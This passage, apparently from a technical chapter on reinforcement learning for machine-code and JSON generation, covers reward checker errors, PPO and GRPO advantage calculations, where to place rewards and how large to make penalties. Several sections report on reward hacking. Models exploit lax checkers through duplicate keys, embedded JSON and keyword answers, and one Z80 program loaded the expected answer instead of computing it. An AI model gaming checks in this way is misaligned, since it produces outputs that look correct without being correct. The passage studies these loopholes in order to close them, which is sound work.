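Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to reward checkers. Ray wrote pairs of checkers, one containing common mistakes and one strict, for arithmetic answers, small Python programs and JSON tool calls (requests for another program to do something, such as send an email). A fuzzer then altered outputs in known ways, and Ray recorded every case that the faulty checker accepted and the strict one rejected.

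Over ten runs, the faulty checkers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none of them. Ray added the checks to the JSON checker one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Checks in force | Wrong tool calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 |
| And the tool's name is right | 374 |
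| And the argument values are right | 187 |
| And there are no extra fields | 124 |
| And no key appears twice | 62 |
| And the output is a single JSON object with nothing around it | 0 |

The last two steps are easy to overlook. Many parsers silently keep one value when a key appears twice, so an email request could name two recipients and still pass the check. Some scripts also search the output for anything resembling JSON, so an object buried in a paragraph passes even though the receiving program couldn't read the output.

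The size of each drop shouldn't guide priorities for a real model, because it reflects how many cases of each kind Ray generated. The JSON set also contained no correct tool calls, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the experiment provides no evidence about false rejects.

Ray ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, a common schema validator, and it accepted none. But all 80 had failed at the parsing stage, so the validator never compared any of them with a schema. Ray recommends reporting a checker's error rates together with the share of cases it parses.

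The arithmetic set did contain correct answers, 40 out of 100. An open-source checker called math-verify accepted all 40, but it also accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers because the right number appeared somewhere in the text without being marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted the same 40 and none of the wrong ones. Its lower acceptance rate, which Ray presents as a drawback of strictness, came entirely from rejecting those ten wrong answers. However, the stricter checker failed to parse 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for math-verify, so it might reject more correct answers from a model that formats them differently.

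Ray also ran a simple learning algorithm that chose among fixed output templates. With the faulty JSON checker, it reached full reward, but the strict checker accepted only 17.8% of its choices. The experiment used no language model, and the templates already contained the exploits. It confirms that reward feedback will lead a learning algorithm to exploit a loophole that is easy to find, but it can't show how quickly a language model would discover one for itself.

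### Checking the model's own outputs

Hand-made cases cover only the faults that somebody thought of. Sampling the starting model's outputs takes little effort and shows which faults the checker is likely to meet. In Zhang's study, each Python task came with about three original tests, and another project had written roughly a hundred more. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

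This small audit predicted well where false accepts would occur. In training with the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on tasks the audit flagged failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The audit's ranking of tasks had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false accepts during training. The method is weaker on hard tasks, where few samples pass. Zhang notes that finding no false accepts among four passing programs is still compatible with a true false-accept rate of 60%.

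The false accepts did surprisingly little harm. Measured reward was 8.37 points higher when training used the original tests than when it used the extra ones, but the two resulting models scored only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. False accepts did not become more common during training, and the starting model had already made most of the same mistakes. The audit could also be used to predict where false accepts would occur in two other model families.

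This result may differ from the collapses that Egashira and colleagues observed because the checkers made different kinds of errors. A model can easily learn a keyword that works on every question, whereas each weak test suite accepted different wrong programs. Zhang's models were also small, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and the main comparison lasted 400 training steps. A disassembler's false accepts seem more like the keyword, because an instruction that it wrongly accepts will pass in any program.

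Watching the reward during training will not reveal false accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method can reliably detect them from the prompts, outputs and verdicts alone. The same checker can return the same scores whether all the outputs it accepts are correct or some are not. Training then proceeds identically and leaves identical records, so telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the checker.

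They also built an extreme case in which a small model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, and the model had already learned from examples that included copied hints. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then audited a random quarter of the accepted outputs for correctness and used the results to adjust each update, which raised the share of correct outputs to 95.2%. The set-up made failure likely, and the audits were always right, which human reviewers are not. Still, the result shows that auditing only some of the outputs can help.

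For a disassembler, such an audit could mean running a sample of accepted programs on a simulator, or having an engineer read a few dozen of them at intervals. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, and publishing the checker's version and settings with the results. The measurement at the end matters because the policy's outputs will have changed during training.

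## Running the PPO update and placing the reward

PPO turns the checker's scores into changes in the model's weights by estimating which tokens were better or worse than expected. The trainer must also choose where in the output to place the score, because one number for a whole program doesn't show which instruction was wrong.

### One iteration with numbers

Suppose the model completes a prompt with four words: 00a00513, which puts 10 in register a0; 00150513, which adds 1; 00057503, which is illegal; and 02a50533, which squares the result. To simplify the arithmetic, each word counts as one token here, although most tokenisers would split eight digits into several.

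As the model samples these tokens, the trainer records the probability of each one. The disassembler then checks the output, and ChatFuzz's formula gives a score of 4 − 5 × 1 = −1. The simplest option is to assign this score to the last token and zero to the others.

The KL penalty comes next. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the standard PPO version, which charges each token separately:

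r_t = score_t − β × log(π(t) / π_ref(t))

Here π(t) is the policy's probability for token t, and π_ref(t) is the reference model's. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives the last instruction a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.2 in the reference model. The KL penalty is then 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The policy gives the illegal word a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.2 in the reference model, so its penalty is negative and adds about 0.07 to its reward. Individual tokens can have negative penalties, but the expected penalty is never negative.

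The value model then estimates how much reward is still to come at each point. If 90% of the model's instructions are valid, an average instruction is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, so an accurate value model predicts 2 before the first of the four instructions. After two valid instructions it predicts 3, because two points are certain and the two remaining instructions are worth 0.5 each on average. After the illegal word it predicts −1.5.

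From these predictions, the trainer calculates the advantages. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, used two formulas:

δ_t = r_t + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

A_t = δ_t + (γκ) × δ_(t+1) + (γκ)² × δ_(t+2) + …

V(t) is the prediction before token t, so δ measures how much better or worse the result at that token was than the value model predicted. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but γ is 1 in this example. The decay factor κ sets how much the δ of later tokens affects earlier tokens. It is usually written λ, but that symbol is already used here for the penalty weight. The table uses κ = 0.95.

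| Instruction | Policy probability | Reference probability | Reward r | Prediction V | Surprise δ | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| li a0, 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 2.0 | +0.50 | −2.69 |
| addi a0, a0, 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 2.5 | +0.46 | −3.36 |
| illegal word | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.07 | 3.0 | −4.43 | −4.02 |
| mul a0, a0, a0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.07 | −1.5 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

The checker's −1 is on "mul", but "mul" gets a positive advantage because the value model had already lowered its prediction after the illegal word. The two valid instructions at the start get negative advantages because κ passes most of the later loss back to them. This should mostly even out over many samples, since other outputs with the same opening will contain no errors. With κ at 0, only δ would remain, which singles out the illegal word here but depends entirely on an accurate value model.

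Finally, the trainer adjusts the weights to maximise the average of this quantity over all tokens:

min(ρ_t × A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t)

The ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability during sampling, so it starts at 1. With ε at 0.2, clipping confines the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The illegal word has a negative advantage, so the update lowers its probability from 0.10. Once the probability reaches 0.08, the minimum selects the clipped term and this sample stops pushing it lower. Ten iterations that each went as far as the clip would bring it to about 1%. The limit isn't strict, because other samples can still move the same probability. If the word became more likely instead, the minimum would select the unclipped term and the sample would keep pushing the probability down.

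The trainer usually makes several passes over the batch, trains the value model to reduce its squared prediction error, and then samples new outputs. Many implementations, including the code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standardise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The textbook's code also records how many tokens fall outside the clipping range, which gives some warning of overly large updates.

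Clipping limits movement away from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits total drift from the reference model. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any penalty. These tasks are very different from training a language model, but the results show how badly unrestricted updates can harm performance.

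### Replacing the value model with a group average

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is harder to train when only the last token gets a score. GRPO removes it. The trainer samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If four outputs score 4, 4, −1 and −6, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 4.15, so the output with one illegal instruction, which scored −1, gets an advantage of −0.30. All its tokens get −0.30, including those in the three valid instructions. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every token in an output always gets the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. GRPO also usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting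 it from the reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

### Why the starting model matters

If every output in a group gets the same score, each score equals the group average and all the advantages are zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update except the KL penalty. PPO has a similar problem, because the value model learns to predict the constant score and its prediction errors shrink towards zero.

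When a checker only passes or fails whole outputs, a group is mixed if it contains both passes and failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of a mixed group as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the number of independent outputs in the group. In groups of eight, a model that succeeds half the time produces a mixed group 99% of the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, only 8% of groups are mixed. Larger groups help, but even with the 64 outputs per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, a model with a 1% success rate would get a mixed group less than half the time.

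When only one output in a group succeeds, the update is also noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that the model then learns about success in that group from a single sample, including any accidental features of that sample.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The starting model couldn't do the task at all, so every output in every group failed. The book recommends starting with an easier task, increasing the difficulty gradually, and checking before training that outputs for the same prompt get different scores. Less extreme cases matter too. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct output correlated at −0.86 with relative test performance, although this doesn't establish that the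 failed groups caused the difference.

More sophisticated algorithms may not help if the model never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find paths through star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes. The model never succeeded before training, and none of four training methods changed that. One method estimated the value of each reasoning step by sampling continuations from it, but every continuation failed, so the estimates were all zero. All four methods worked on smaller graphs, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

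Mixing in easier graphs solved the problem without any change to the algorithm, but only if they required the same skill. Graphs with five branches of five nodes helped, but those with only two branches did not, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. A trainer who starts a machine-code model on short completions should therefore check that the improvement carries over to longer ones.

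Counting valid units also helps when the starting model often writes invalid output. If each instruction has a 50% chance of being valid, a 20-instruction output will be entirely valid about once in a million attempts, so an all-or-nothing score would give almost no information. ChatFuzz's formula would still score an output with eight illegal instructions higher than one with twelve. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast programs, similarly gives different scores to different failures. A response with no usable program scores −0.05, one that does not compile scores 0, one that crashes scores 0.05, and one that runs but gives the wrong result scores 0.10.

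### A hobbyist's Z80 experiment

PPO can also make a model worse after a reasonable start. One hobbyist trained small models to write machine code for the Z80, an 8-bit processor. An emulator ran each program, and the reward depended on whether the program produced the required result. After some supervised training, accuracy reached 60% in the first epoch of PPO but fell to 2% by the third. A KL penalty delayed the collapse without preventing it. With a coefficient of 0.5, accuracy collapsed by the fourth epoch, while 2.0 kept it above 50% for the first three. The hobbyist then gave up on reinforcement learning, expanded the script that had generated the supervised examples to cover every training task, and trained a model only to imitate the script's programs. That model solved all 16 test tasks.

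The experiment doesn't support the hobbyist's general conclusion that reinforcement learning is actively harmful when code has to be correct. The successful model had more training examples than the earlier models, and only its input included the expected result. In one task, its program was supposed to test whether a register held zero, but it just loaded the expected answer. The 16 test tasks were also among the model's 200 training tasks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it can solve new ones.

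The hobbyist's explanation for PPO's failure is also doubtful. The hobbyist blames a reward with no partial credit, but the printed reward function does give partial credit. It scores a wrong answer as −5 × (1 − match), where match measures how closely the result agrees with the expected one, so a half-matching result would lose 2.5 points, not 5. A more likely cause, which the hobbyist also mentions, is the value model, which started untrained and had to learn while the policy was already changing. The hobbyist's reward was also for correctness, and a disassembler's reward should be easier to learn from because it can credit individual instructions even when the program as a whole is useless.

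### One score at the end or one per instruction

The trainer can split the score of −1 into its parts, +1, +1, −4 and +1, and attach each to the instruction that produced it. The total stays the same, and with no discount and an accurate value model, so do the advantages, because the value model's predictions already account for what each instruction contributed. The advantages differ when the value model is poor. The table below compares a value model that always predicts zero with an accurate one, leaving out the KL penalty.

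| Instruction | Score at end, predictions all zero | Score per instruction, predictions all zero | Either placement, accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| li a0, 10 | −0.86 | −0.80 | −2.66 |
| addi a0, a0, 1 | −0.90 | −1.90 | −3.32 |
| illegal word | −0.95 | −3.05 | −4.03 |
| mul a0, a0, a0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

A single score at the end gives the largest penalty to the valid "mul" because it came last, whereas a score per instruction gives it to the illegal word from the first update. Scoring each instruction should therefore help most early in training and with long outputs, where a value model has more to learn.

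GRPO can also use separate scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which the trainer standardises the scores of all the steps in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onwards. Without standardisation, the four instructions would get advantages of −1, −2, −3 and +1.

A disassembler can't score anything smaller than a complete instruction. If an instruction spans several tokens, the trainer can attach the score to the last token or share it among all of them. The disassembler can't identify which token is at fault. For example, changing the 7 to a 3 in the invalid word 00057503 would produce a valid load instruction, but so would some other changes.

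### GenHuzz's token rewards

GenHuzz, which its developers found needs far fewer tests than ChatFuzz, gives a reward for every instruction. It writes assembly instead of raw binary. Wu and colleagues gave each opcode (the name of an operation, such as "addi"), operand and number its own token, whereas standard tokenisers can split an opcode into pieces, which makes it easier for a model to assemble one that doesn't exist. The vocabulary stays small because RISC-V needs only about 500 opcodes and operands. The model has only about 12 million parameters. It was first trained on five million randomly generated instructions, so it could write individual instructions accurately before PPO began.

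Whether an instruction is valid and whether it runs are separate questions, so Wu and colleagues distinguish four statuses.

| Status | What happened | Validity reward | Coverage reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and executed | The instruction ran normally | +0.1 | Yes |
| Valid and unexecuted | A branch skipped it, or an earlier exception ended the test | +0.1 | No |
| Valid and failed | It raised an exception, which ended the test | +0.1 | Apparently not |
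| Invalid and unexecuted | It broke the rules of the instruction set | −0.7 | No |

The full reward is the validity reward, plus 0.2 times the hardware coverage, plus a bonus of 0.4 if the test reaches higher coverage than any earlier test. One invalid token cancels the validity reward of seven valid ones. Valid instructions that never run still receive some reward because they can affect what the model writes next, and an instruction that raises an exception may be useful in a test.

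GenHuzz removes invalid instructions before running the test but keeps them in the training data with their penalty. In the four-instruction example, "mul" would still run and could earn a coverage reward, whereas a real processor would raise an exception at the illegal word. To tie the coverage reward closely to what each instruction adds, GenHuzz runs a test of N instructions as N separate programs, each one instruction longer than the last. This requires more simulation.

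The value model starts as a copy of the trained language model with one extra output layer, so it has already learned the patterns of assembly code. Wu and colleagues also gave it five times the policy's learning rate to help it keep up. Their advantage formula uses only the one-step δ and leaves out the δs of later steps, so accurate value predictions matter a great deal.

Rewarding coverage creates a problem that rewarding validity alone does not. A test that reaches a new part of the chip is useful once, but if the reward depends only on that test's own coverage, the model can earn it again by writing the same test. PPO makes the successful instructions more likely, so the others appear less often and some eventually almost disappear. Wu and colleagues added the bonus for record coverage to encourage new tests. If coverage still stops rising, a reset module restores the language model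 and the value model to their weights from before PPO. Without the module, coverage levelled off early. Resetting suits a fuzzer, which can keep the useful tests and discard the model, but not a trainer who wants to keep the final model, because it erases what the model learned from PPO.

When Wu and colleagues trained GenHuzz on coverage alone, the model wrote invalid syntax and repeated the same instructions. They describe the repetition as reward hacking and attribute it to the missing bonus, which is reasonable, but the experiment also removed the validity reward, so the two effects can't be separated. They write in one place that the model became unstable and quickly lost its ability to generate varied instructions, and in another that coverage still improved. Resets might explain both. The experiment also kept the rewards on individual instructions, so it provides no evidence that this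 placement works better than a single score at the end.

### Evidence on placing the penalty at the error

A disassembler already reports the address of each illegal word, so putting the penalty there requires almost no extra computation. Experiments on proofs, programs and structured data suggest that placing the penalty this precisely usually helps, but only a little.

The closest match is *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), which uses the Lean proof checker to score each step of a proof. In a failed proof, each step before the first error receives −0.05, and the faulty step and every step after it receive −0.1. The method adds these step rewards to GRPO's usual reward for the whole proof. On MiniF2F, a standard collection of formal mathematics problems, the share that the main model solved within 64 attempts rose by 2.5 percentage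 points, compared with 1.2 when only the whole proof was rewarded. On the ProofNet collection, the two methods tied at 19.0%. Step rewards alone did worse on both collections.

They also tested different positions for the reward within a step. Placing it on the first token solved 59.2% of MiniF2F problems, compared with 57.8% for spreading it over all the step's tokens and 57.5% for placing it on the last. They explain that the first token names the proof technique and so determines much of what follows. In assembly, the first token is the opcode, which plays a similar role. In a 32-bit word written in hexadecimal, however, the digits that identify the operation come mostly towards the end, so rewarding the first token may not work as well for a model like ChatFuzz's.

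Treating everything after the first error as wrong also helped, and the MiniF2F score fell to 58.2% without that rule. The rule makes sense for a proof because later steps depend on earlier ones. It would be a mistake for fixed-length machine code, where the disassembler can check each word separately. If the code mixes 16-bit and 32-bit instructions, one wrong length can change how the disassembler decodes everything after it, so a rule like Kim and Yun's is easier to justify.

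Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, tried the same idea on Python. If a program failed to compile or crashed, they applied the whole advantage to the tokens at the reported location of the error. If it ran but gave a wrong answer, they compared its execution with that of a correct program and applied the advantage where the two first diverged. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score rose from 79.0% with ordinary GRPO to 82.1%, a difference of about five problems. Choosing a location at random gave 79.6%, so most of the gain seems to come from finding the right place. But only about 8% of the training samples had compiler or runtime errors, and they did not test the treatment of those errors separately. They also expect the method to help little when the starting model makes mostly syntax errors, which is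 when a validity reward would be most useful.

A penalty may belong on more than the faulty text. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorCredit*, trained models to reason about a product and then fill in fields such as its weight and whether it folds. Ordinary GRPO could penalise a correct answer about folding because of errors in other fields. Li and colleagues therefore applied each field's advantage both to that field's tokens and to the reasoning sentences the model had used for it, as estimated from attention weights. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the error in predicting weight fell by 5.74 percentage points, and the score for predicting whether a product folds rose by 1.76. Crediting reasoning in this way is possible when a model plans a JSON object before writing it, but not when it writes machine code directly.

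Some finer-grained rewards made no difference or did harm. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) added three measures of the quality of proof steps to a simple reward for success or failure. One helped slightly, and the other two did slightly worse than the simple reward alone. These measures judged how powerful or efficient a step was, not whether it was valid, so the result is mainly a warning against rewarding something just because a program can measure it. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* reports a gain from scoring each line of a program instead of only the finished text, but gives it as 5.1% in one place and 4.4% in another. Its scores came from neural networks trained on different data, so the placement of the reward was not the only difference.

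Severely malformed output may have no location to penalise. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains a model to repair programs, divides the reward among the lines the model edited. If it can't parse the output well enough to find those lines, it puts the whole score on the final token. A JSON checker would need a similar fallback for a response that contains no JSON.

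## Setting the size of the penalty

Rostami and colleagues deduct five points for each illegal instruction but give no reason for choosing five. The penalty weight λ affects how strongly training discourages errors. If the model controls the length of its output, λ also determines whether it scores more by continuing or by stopping. With some algorithms, however, changing λ has no effect. These effects are easiest to see when validity is the only goal, so that any valid output counts as a success, even a useless one.

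### When writing more raises the score

ChatFuzz's formula, with the 5 replaced by λ, is N − λ × Invalid. A valid instruction is worth 1 point and an invalid one 1 − λ, or −4 at ChatFuzz's λ of 5. If the next instruction has a probability p of being invalid, writing it changes the score on average by:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − λ) = 1 − λp

With a penalty weight of λ = 5, writing another instruction changes the expected score by 1 − 5p, where p is the probability that the instruction is invalid. This raises the expected score if p is below 20%, but above that the model would do better to stop. For other weights, the break-even point is p = 1/λ.

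| λ | Points for an invalid instruction | Break-even invalid share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | −1 | 50% |
| 5 | −4 | 20% |
| 10 | −9 | 10% |
| 20 | −19 | 5% |

If λ is 1 or less, a model that controls the length of its output can add invalid instructions without ever lowering its score.

At λ = 5, a program of 20 instructions, two of them invalid, scores 20 − 10 = 10, the same as a program of 10 valid instructions. A program of 30 valid no-operations scores 30. Raising λ to 20 would lower the first program's score to −20 and leave the other two scores unchanged. No value of λ would bring the no-operations below the 10-instruction program, because λ multiplies only the number of invalid instructions and neither program has any.

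These sums show which behaviour earns the most reward, but ChatFuzz may not have behaved that way. Rostami and colleagues don't report how long its outputs were or describe any rule about length. A policy may also never reach the highest-scoring behaviour, because the KL penalty prevents it or because the policy rarely samples that behaviour.

The relevant p is the chance of an error in the next instruction, given what the model has already written. If errors become more common late in a sequence, the model scores more by stopping where p passes 20%, even if the average p is much lower. The value of p also changes during training. A model that starts with 30% of its instructions invalid scores more by stopping early, but if training brings its error rate below 20%, it scores more by continuing. Outputs could therefore get shorter and then longer in the same run, without any change to the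 reward.

A fixed output length removes this problem. If every output has 20 instructions, N is always 20, so the model can't gain by padding or stopping early, and scores differ only in the number of invalid instructions. λ then sets the scale of those differences. The model can still gain by replacing a risky instruction with a no-operation, which is always valid. A maximum length alone limits only padding, and a minimum length alone limits only early stopping.

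The same sum works for GenHuzz's validity reward of 0.1 per valid token and −0.7 per invalid one. If a share p of the tokens is invalid, the average is:

0.1 × (1 − p) − 0.7 × p = 0.1 − 0.8p

In GenHuzz, the expected validity reward for another token falls to zero at an error rate of 12.5%. With rewards measured in units of 0.1, this is equivalent to a λ of 8, so the break-even error rate is lower than ChatFuzz's. Valid instructions that run can also earn a coverage reward, which raises GenHuzz's break-even rate.

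However, Wu and colleagues let GenHuzz generate until it reaches a preset number of tokens, so the model can't respond to a high error rate by stopping early. A smaller distortion remains because the limit counts tokens, not instructions, which favours short invalid instructions over long ones. Each invalid token earns 0.8 less reward than a valid one, so an invalid instruction loses 1.6 if it is two tokens long and 4.0 if it is five.

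### Four shapes of reward

ChatFuzz's formula turns the checker's results into a number by counting. A trainer could instead reward the share of instructions that are valid, or give a reward of +1 if the whole output is valid and −1 if it isn't.

| Output | Count, λ = 5 | Share valid | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 valid instruction | 1 | 1.00 | +1 |
| 10 valid instructions | 10 | 1.00 | +1 |
| 30 valid no-operations | 30 | 1.00 | +1 |
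| 20 instructions, 2 invalid | 10 | 0.90 | −1 |
| 20 instructions, 10 invalid | −30 | 0.50 | −1 |

Rewarding the share of valid instructions removes the gain from padding. If every instruction is equally likely to be invalid, the expected share is the same at any length. But a single valid instruction already gets the maximum score, so if errors become more likely further into the output, the model is again rewarded for stopping early. A mistake also lowers the score more in a short program than in a long one: one invalid instruction takes off 0.20 in a program of five and 0.02 in a program of fifty.

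A binary reward suits formats in which one error makes the whole output unusable, such as a JSON document that another program has to parse. However, a binary reward favours short outputs more strongly than a reward based on the share of valid instructions. If each instruction has a 90% chance of being valid, a program of five is entirely valid 59% of the time and a program of twenty only 12% of the time. When Korbak and colleagues trained on a binary compilability reward without a KL penalty, most of the resulting functions were one-liners.

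Graded rewards give different scores to different kinds of failure. The best-known scale for code appears in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced PPOCoder. A program that passes all its unit tests scores +1, one that fails a test −0.3, one that crashes −0.6, and one that doesn't compile −1. A program that compiles but crashes therefore scores 0.4 more than one that doesn't compile, while a program that passes every test scores 1.3 more than one that fails a test. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four values and credits several earlier systems, including CodeRL.

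PPOCoder achieved its large improvement in validity without this scale, which requires unit tests. The improvement came in code completion, where the model had to supply the last 25 tokens of a Python function. There were no tests for this task, so the compiler added only +1 or −1 to the reward. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share that exactly matched the original barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. The steady match rate suggests that the model hadn't switched to trivial code, although a 25-token ending leaves limited room to do so.

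The reward in that experiment also included two measures of similarity to the original code. In a separate test on translating Java to Python, the compiler signal alone improved results only slightly, which the paper attributes to the model receiving a single score at the end. Adding the similarity measures helped more. The gain of about 46 percentage points therefore can't be credited to the compiler's +1 and −1 alone. These experiments also don't show whether −0.3 and −0.6 were good choices for the middle of the graded scale.

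A graded scale can work for validity alone. A JSON checker might give −1 to text that doesn't parse, −0.3 to JSON that parses but breaks the schema, and +1 to a valid document. However, the model may learn to keep producing output that earns the middle reward. Suppose it can always write an empty object, which parses but lacks the required fields, or attempt the full document, which is valid with probability s and otherwise fails to parse. The attempt earns 2s − 1 on average, which exceeds −0.3 only if s is above 35%. If the middle reward is −0.9, the threshold drops to 5%. When the starting model rarely succeeds, the rewards for failure should therefore be close together, and most of the scale should lie between the best failure and success.

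### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the reward competes with the cost of leaving the reference model, and it's possible to work out exactly where the two balance. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of output y, π_ref(y) the reference model's, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise the objective that Dou and colleagues write out, the average reward minus the penalty:

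J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define another distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

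J(π) = β log Z − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, under which each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

For a binary reward, let Δ be the gap between the score for a valid output and the score for an invalid one. Every valid output gets the same multiplier, and it's exp(Δ/β) times the multiplier for an invalid output. If v is the validity rate of the reference model and v* that of the best policy, then:

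v* / (1 − v*) = v / (1 − v) × exp(Δ/β)

So the odds of a valid output rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β). Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same result as rewards of 2 and 0, because only the gap Δ matters. The table applies the formula to a model that starts with 5% valid outputs and to one that starts with 56%, the rate Korbak and colleagues measured for Python functions.

| Δ/β | Best validity rate from 5% | Best validity rate from 56% |
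|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 99.97% |

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so an average starting rate can mislead. An overall rate of 56% might combine easy prompts at 95% with hard ones at 5%, and at a Δ/β of 4 the hard ones would still fail about a quarter of the time. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about a related calculation, in which the penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the samples. That calculation needs the success rate for the individual prompt, which a global average generally doesn't estimate.

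In practice, Δ/β is often far larger than the values in the table. Dou and colleagues set β to 0.02 with a reward that ranges from −1 to +1, so Δ/β is 100 across the full range and the odds rise by a factor of about 10^43. Even the 0.3 difference in reward between a crash and a failed test raises the odds by a factor of more than three million. With a β this small, the spacing of the levels makes almost no difference to the best policy. It can still matter during training, which ends long before the policy reaches that optimum. Δ/β therefore can't be used to predict what a run of a few thousand steps will achieve.

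The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of valid outputs, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. If the reference model writes one valid program twice as often as another, so does the best policy. As Δ/β grows, the best policy approaches the reference model with its invalid outputs removed, which is the distribution that Korbak and colleagues tried to approximate. Without a KL penalty, nothing preserves these relative probabilities, because a policy that always writes the same valid program gets the maximum reward.

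Keeping these relative probabilities doesn't keep the average length the same. Suppose the reference model writes programs of 10 and 30 instructions equally often, and each instruction has a 90% chance of being valid. About 35% of the short programs are entirely valid, but only 4% of the long ones are. If we remove the invalid programs, 89% of the rest are short. This effect alone makes the best policy under a binary reward produce shorter output.

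A count reward also changes the balance among valid outputs. Under N − λ × Invalid, a valid program of 30 instructions scores 20 points more than a valid program of 10, so the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of the long program to the short one by exp(20/β). That factor is about 7 at a β of 10 and about 485 million at a β of 1. Much of the reward's effect may then be to lengthen programs rather than to make them valid.

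Dropping N and using −λ × Invalid would fix this, because every valid output then scores zero whatever its length. But an empty output also scores zero, the highest possible score, so the trainer would have to combine this reward with a fixed or minimum length.

### When normalisation cancels the penalty

When the reward has only two levels, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between them. In a group of three valid outputs and one invalid one, for example, making the penalty larger doesn't change any output's advantage.

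| Reward for valid / invalid | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if valid | Advantage if invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1 / −100 | −24.25 | 43.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 points multiplies the rewards' differences from the group mean and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are identical. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models that work with high-resolution images, proves more generally that GRPO's advantages don't change if the trainer multiplies all the rewards in a group by a positive number or adds a constant to them.

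What determines the advantages instead is the share of valid outputs in the group. If that share is v, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that they are:

valid: √((1 − v) / v)

invalid: −√(v / (1 − v))

In a group of eight outputs, a single invalid output gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas seven invalid outputs get −0.38 each. GRPO therefore penalises rare errors more heavily than common ones, and changing the reward's two levels doesn't alter this.

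The result also holds for rewards with more than two levels. If every output has the same length, N − λ × Invalid is a constant minus λ times the number of errors, so λ cancels. Sweeping λ from 1 to 100 with GRPO and a fixed length would repeat the same experiment, apart from random variation between runs. With groups of two, λ has little effect even when lengths vary. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so λ matters only if it changes which output scores higher.

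In larger groups whose outputs vary in length, λ still affects the trade-off between length and errors. The table shows the advantages for a group of the three outputs compared earlier.

| Output | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
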